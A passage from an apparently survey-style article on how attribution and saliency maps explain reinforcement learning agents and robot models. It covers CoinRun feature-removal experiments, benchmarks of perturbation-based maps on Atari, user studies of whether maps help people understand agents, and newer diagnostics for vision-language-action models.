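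They conclude that maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. The experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, and the team chose claims that looked interesting, so the results don't show how often such claims are wrong. Such claims still need testing, because all three seemed reasonable to people who watched the maps, and none held up in its original form.

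### Features in a game with varied levels

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had more success by combining attribution with a search for features, and by testing the features it found. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

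"Understanding RL Vision" applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, with zero activation as the baseline. This gives each channel a score at each position for how much it raised or lowered the value function's output. A positive score is "good news" about the agent's chance of finishing the level, and a negative score is "bad news".

The layer had 32 channels, too many to inspect on every frame, so the team collected attributions from a few thousand frames and used non-negative factorization to reduce the channels to a few directions. CRAFT later applied the same technique to activations. Factorizing attributions favours features that affect the value over features that are merely active. The researchers named each direction by looking at the screen patches that activated it most. In one example, the four directions were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and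 enemies moving right or the agent itself.

The agent failed a level about once in 200 attempts, and the team could usually work out why from coloured maps of these features. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The network had no memory, so the hidden buzzsaw no longer affected its choice. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. The maps also explained some odd jumps in the value. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature.

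These are selected examples, and they could be good stories like those Atrey and colleagues criticised. The team therefore made a prediction that could fail. If a direction v really represents buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent collide with buzzsaws and leave its other skills intact. With v scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each activation vector a with

a − (a·v)v

before the next layer uses it. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (5, 5), then a·v = 7 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which contains nothing in the direction of v. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

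| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both edits had the effects expected from the features' names. The second edit also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, which is consistent because enemies can turn around. These results are much better evidence than a convincing map. But in the last row, making the buzzsaws invisible caused about two and a half times as many buzzsaw failures as removing the feature, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the maps hadn't revealed.

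The edits also provide stronger evidence for what the features detect than for the attribution scores. Hilton and colleagues report that the scores sometimes had the wrong sign, such as a positive score for a buzzsaw. They suspect that this happens when two things usually appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so a network that should add 2% to the value there could add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall. For the same reason, a positive score for the coin can't show that the agent is pursuing the coin rather than the end of the level. In later experiments that moved the coin, agents trained on CoinRun still headed for the end of the level.

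The method worked only for agents trained on many different levels. The team trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's eight features were interpretable. The table averages their results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
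| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels seems to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. When there are many levels, memorising stops working, and the network has to detect coins and enemies wherever they appear. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features arise when the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of detail, a hypothesis they call "highly unproven". In CoinRun only the arrangement of objects varies, and only the third of five convolutional layers, which locates objects, was easy to interpret. The judgements of interpretability were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess the number of levels, and the team stopped the evaluation once the trend seemed clear.

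This may partly explain why the Atari results were worse. Atari games start in nearly the same way every time, so an agent can do well by memorising, and its network may have no concept of "tunnel" for a map to show.

### Randomization and insertion tests

The tests used on classifiers also work on agents. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the blur method on agents that output Q-values, using 1,000 frames from each of four games.

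In the randomization test, the blur method's maps changed little when the team randomized the output layer's weights, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. To find out why, the team tried painting the regions black instead of blurring them, which made little difference. They also tried scoring only the chosen action instead of adding up the changes for all actions, which made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection to scores that include every action.

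A Q-value reflects both the value of the state and how much better the chosen action is than usual. For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues tracked either the Q-value or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state and so measures only the action's contribution. They started from screens covered in either black or random pixels. The table shows the results for Pac-Man, where higher scores are better.

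| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, black | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

On a black screen, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, as their formulas would suggest. With random pixels, both did worse than a random map, probably mainly because both had used black to make their maps. When the team made the occlusion maps with grey instead, the maps' Q-value score on random pixels rose to 2.98, but their results on black fell to about the level of a random map. These methods therefore measured how the agent reacts to one kind of covering more than which parts of the screen it needs in general. The results also varied greatly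 between frames, even though the researchers had tuned each method's settings for this test.

In the maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods regularly did. The score helps predict future reward, so it can affect the agent's value estimate without affecting its next move. Readers should check which output a map explains before inferring a strategy from a highlighted score.

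*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) argues that the basic obstacle is that nobody knows a network's true reason for an action. It proposes testing explanation methods on a simulation of the Atari console itself, whose workings are fully known, so that the maps could be compared with a correct answer. As with the formula in *ShapBPT*, success may not carry over to trained networks.

### What people learn from the maps

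Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that used hint pixels and a control, first without attribution maps and then with them. Without maps, 35.5% thought the control agent had the more robust strategy and 48.4% chose the hint-pixel agent. With maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the hint-pixel agent. Some of the improvement could have come from watching twice. The task also suited the maps, because the fault was a visible object in an odd place.

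Predicting the agent's next move is harder. In Iyer and colleagues' study, 40 people watched clips of Pac-Man and predicted which way it would turn. Those who then saw object maps were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw ordinary screenshots. The difference varied widely between clips. In one, Pac-Man could go left towards a cherry or down towards some pellets. Of those who saw screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might, while 60% of those who saw maps correctly predicted that it would go down. In another clip, screenshots led to better predictions. The maps didn't show the walls or what the objects were, so showing both pictures together might have helped more than either alone.

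Puri and colleagues gave 40 experienced chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 72.41% of them with SARFA maps, 56.67% without maps, 40.84% with maps from the blur method and 24.60% with object maps. The paper's discussion describes the object maps as marginally better than no maps, which contradicts these figures. A map that explains an engine's winning move also hints at the solution, so the study shows that SARFA gives good hints but doesn't show that players understood how the engine works.

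Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested understanding more directly. They recruited 124 students with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game where it repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game. A second also saw attribution maps, which the researchers described as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". A third saw bars that split each action's expected reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. The fourth saw both. After 14 decisions, the participants described how the agent worked.

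Only the group that saw both maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Maps and bars helped people notice different things. Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen maps. The agent also wrongly expected penalties for attacking its friends, even when its chosen action wouldn't harm them. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. A map can show that a friendly fort affected the decision, but not that the agent expected to be punished for attacking it.

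More information didn't reliably improve predictions of the next attack. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People given neither explanation used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. Some of those given both tried to take everything into account and got confused. No group's predictions improved over the session.

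### Newer work on agents and robots

Some recent studies use maps to make a measurable prediction and test it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up LRP maps over 50 fixed frames to get the share of importance that falls on each object. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares must come from the network.

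In one study, researchers trained Breakout agents with four standard algorithms, DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. By the end of training, the attribution maps assigned about 60% of the importance to the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

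In a version of Pong with two balls, Beylier and colleagues made the agents choose which ball to hit. The agents usually chose the ball with the larger share of importance, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

These results are better evidence for maps than most of the claims Atrey and colleagues reviewed, because the maps matched differences in behaviour that didn't show up in the agents' ordinary scores. But the claims here are also more modest, since they concern which objects matter on average, not what the agent is planning. Someone also has to define the objects beforehand. The shares of importance don't measure reliance precisely, since bricks had 20% of the importance for agents that the new colour didn't affect at all.

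Another of their experiments, in which a simulated arm had to press the correct one of four buttons, is less convincing. The agent seemed to rely more on its sense of where its joints were than on sight, and the team suspected that it had memorised the buttons' positions. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more importance, as expected, but they also performed very badly, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 on the original task. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would have tested the suspicion more directly.

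Similar questions arise for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Many of these models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, but they too can act well for the wrong reason. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask parts of the image to measure their effect on the predicted action, then calculate what share of the importance falls on things irrelevant to the task. This share predicted how well the models handled new conditions across a range of manipulation tasks, and the masking maps were more faithful than existing methods in their experiments. A developer could use it to compare models before deployment, if someone can say in advance what is irrelevant.

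Attention maps of these models need the same kind of check. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masks the target object, the gripper, the rest of the robot or the background, and tests whether the robot can still do its task. It interprets each drop in performance based on what was masked and how the masked area was filled, since masking the gripper is a very different change from masking a patch of wall.

*Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) examines robots that follow directions such as "turn at the red door". It records whether the map highlights the named landmark (V = 1) and whether the action is acceptable (A = 1), then calculates

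risk difference = Pr(V = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(V = 1 | A = 0)

For example, if the map highlights the door in 60% of acceptable actions and 55% of failures, the difference is only 0.05, and a highlighted door barely helps predict whether the robot will turn correctly. Even a larger difference could arise because close, easily visible doors make both the highlight and the correct turn more likely. The audit therefore also alters the image and compares the result with a matched control.
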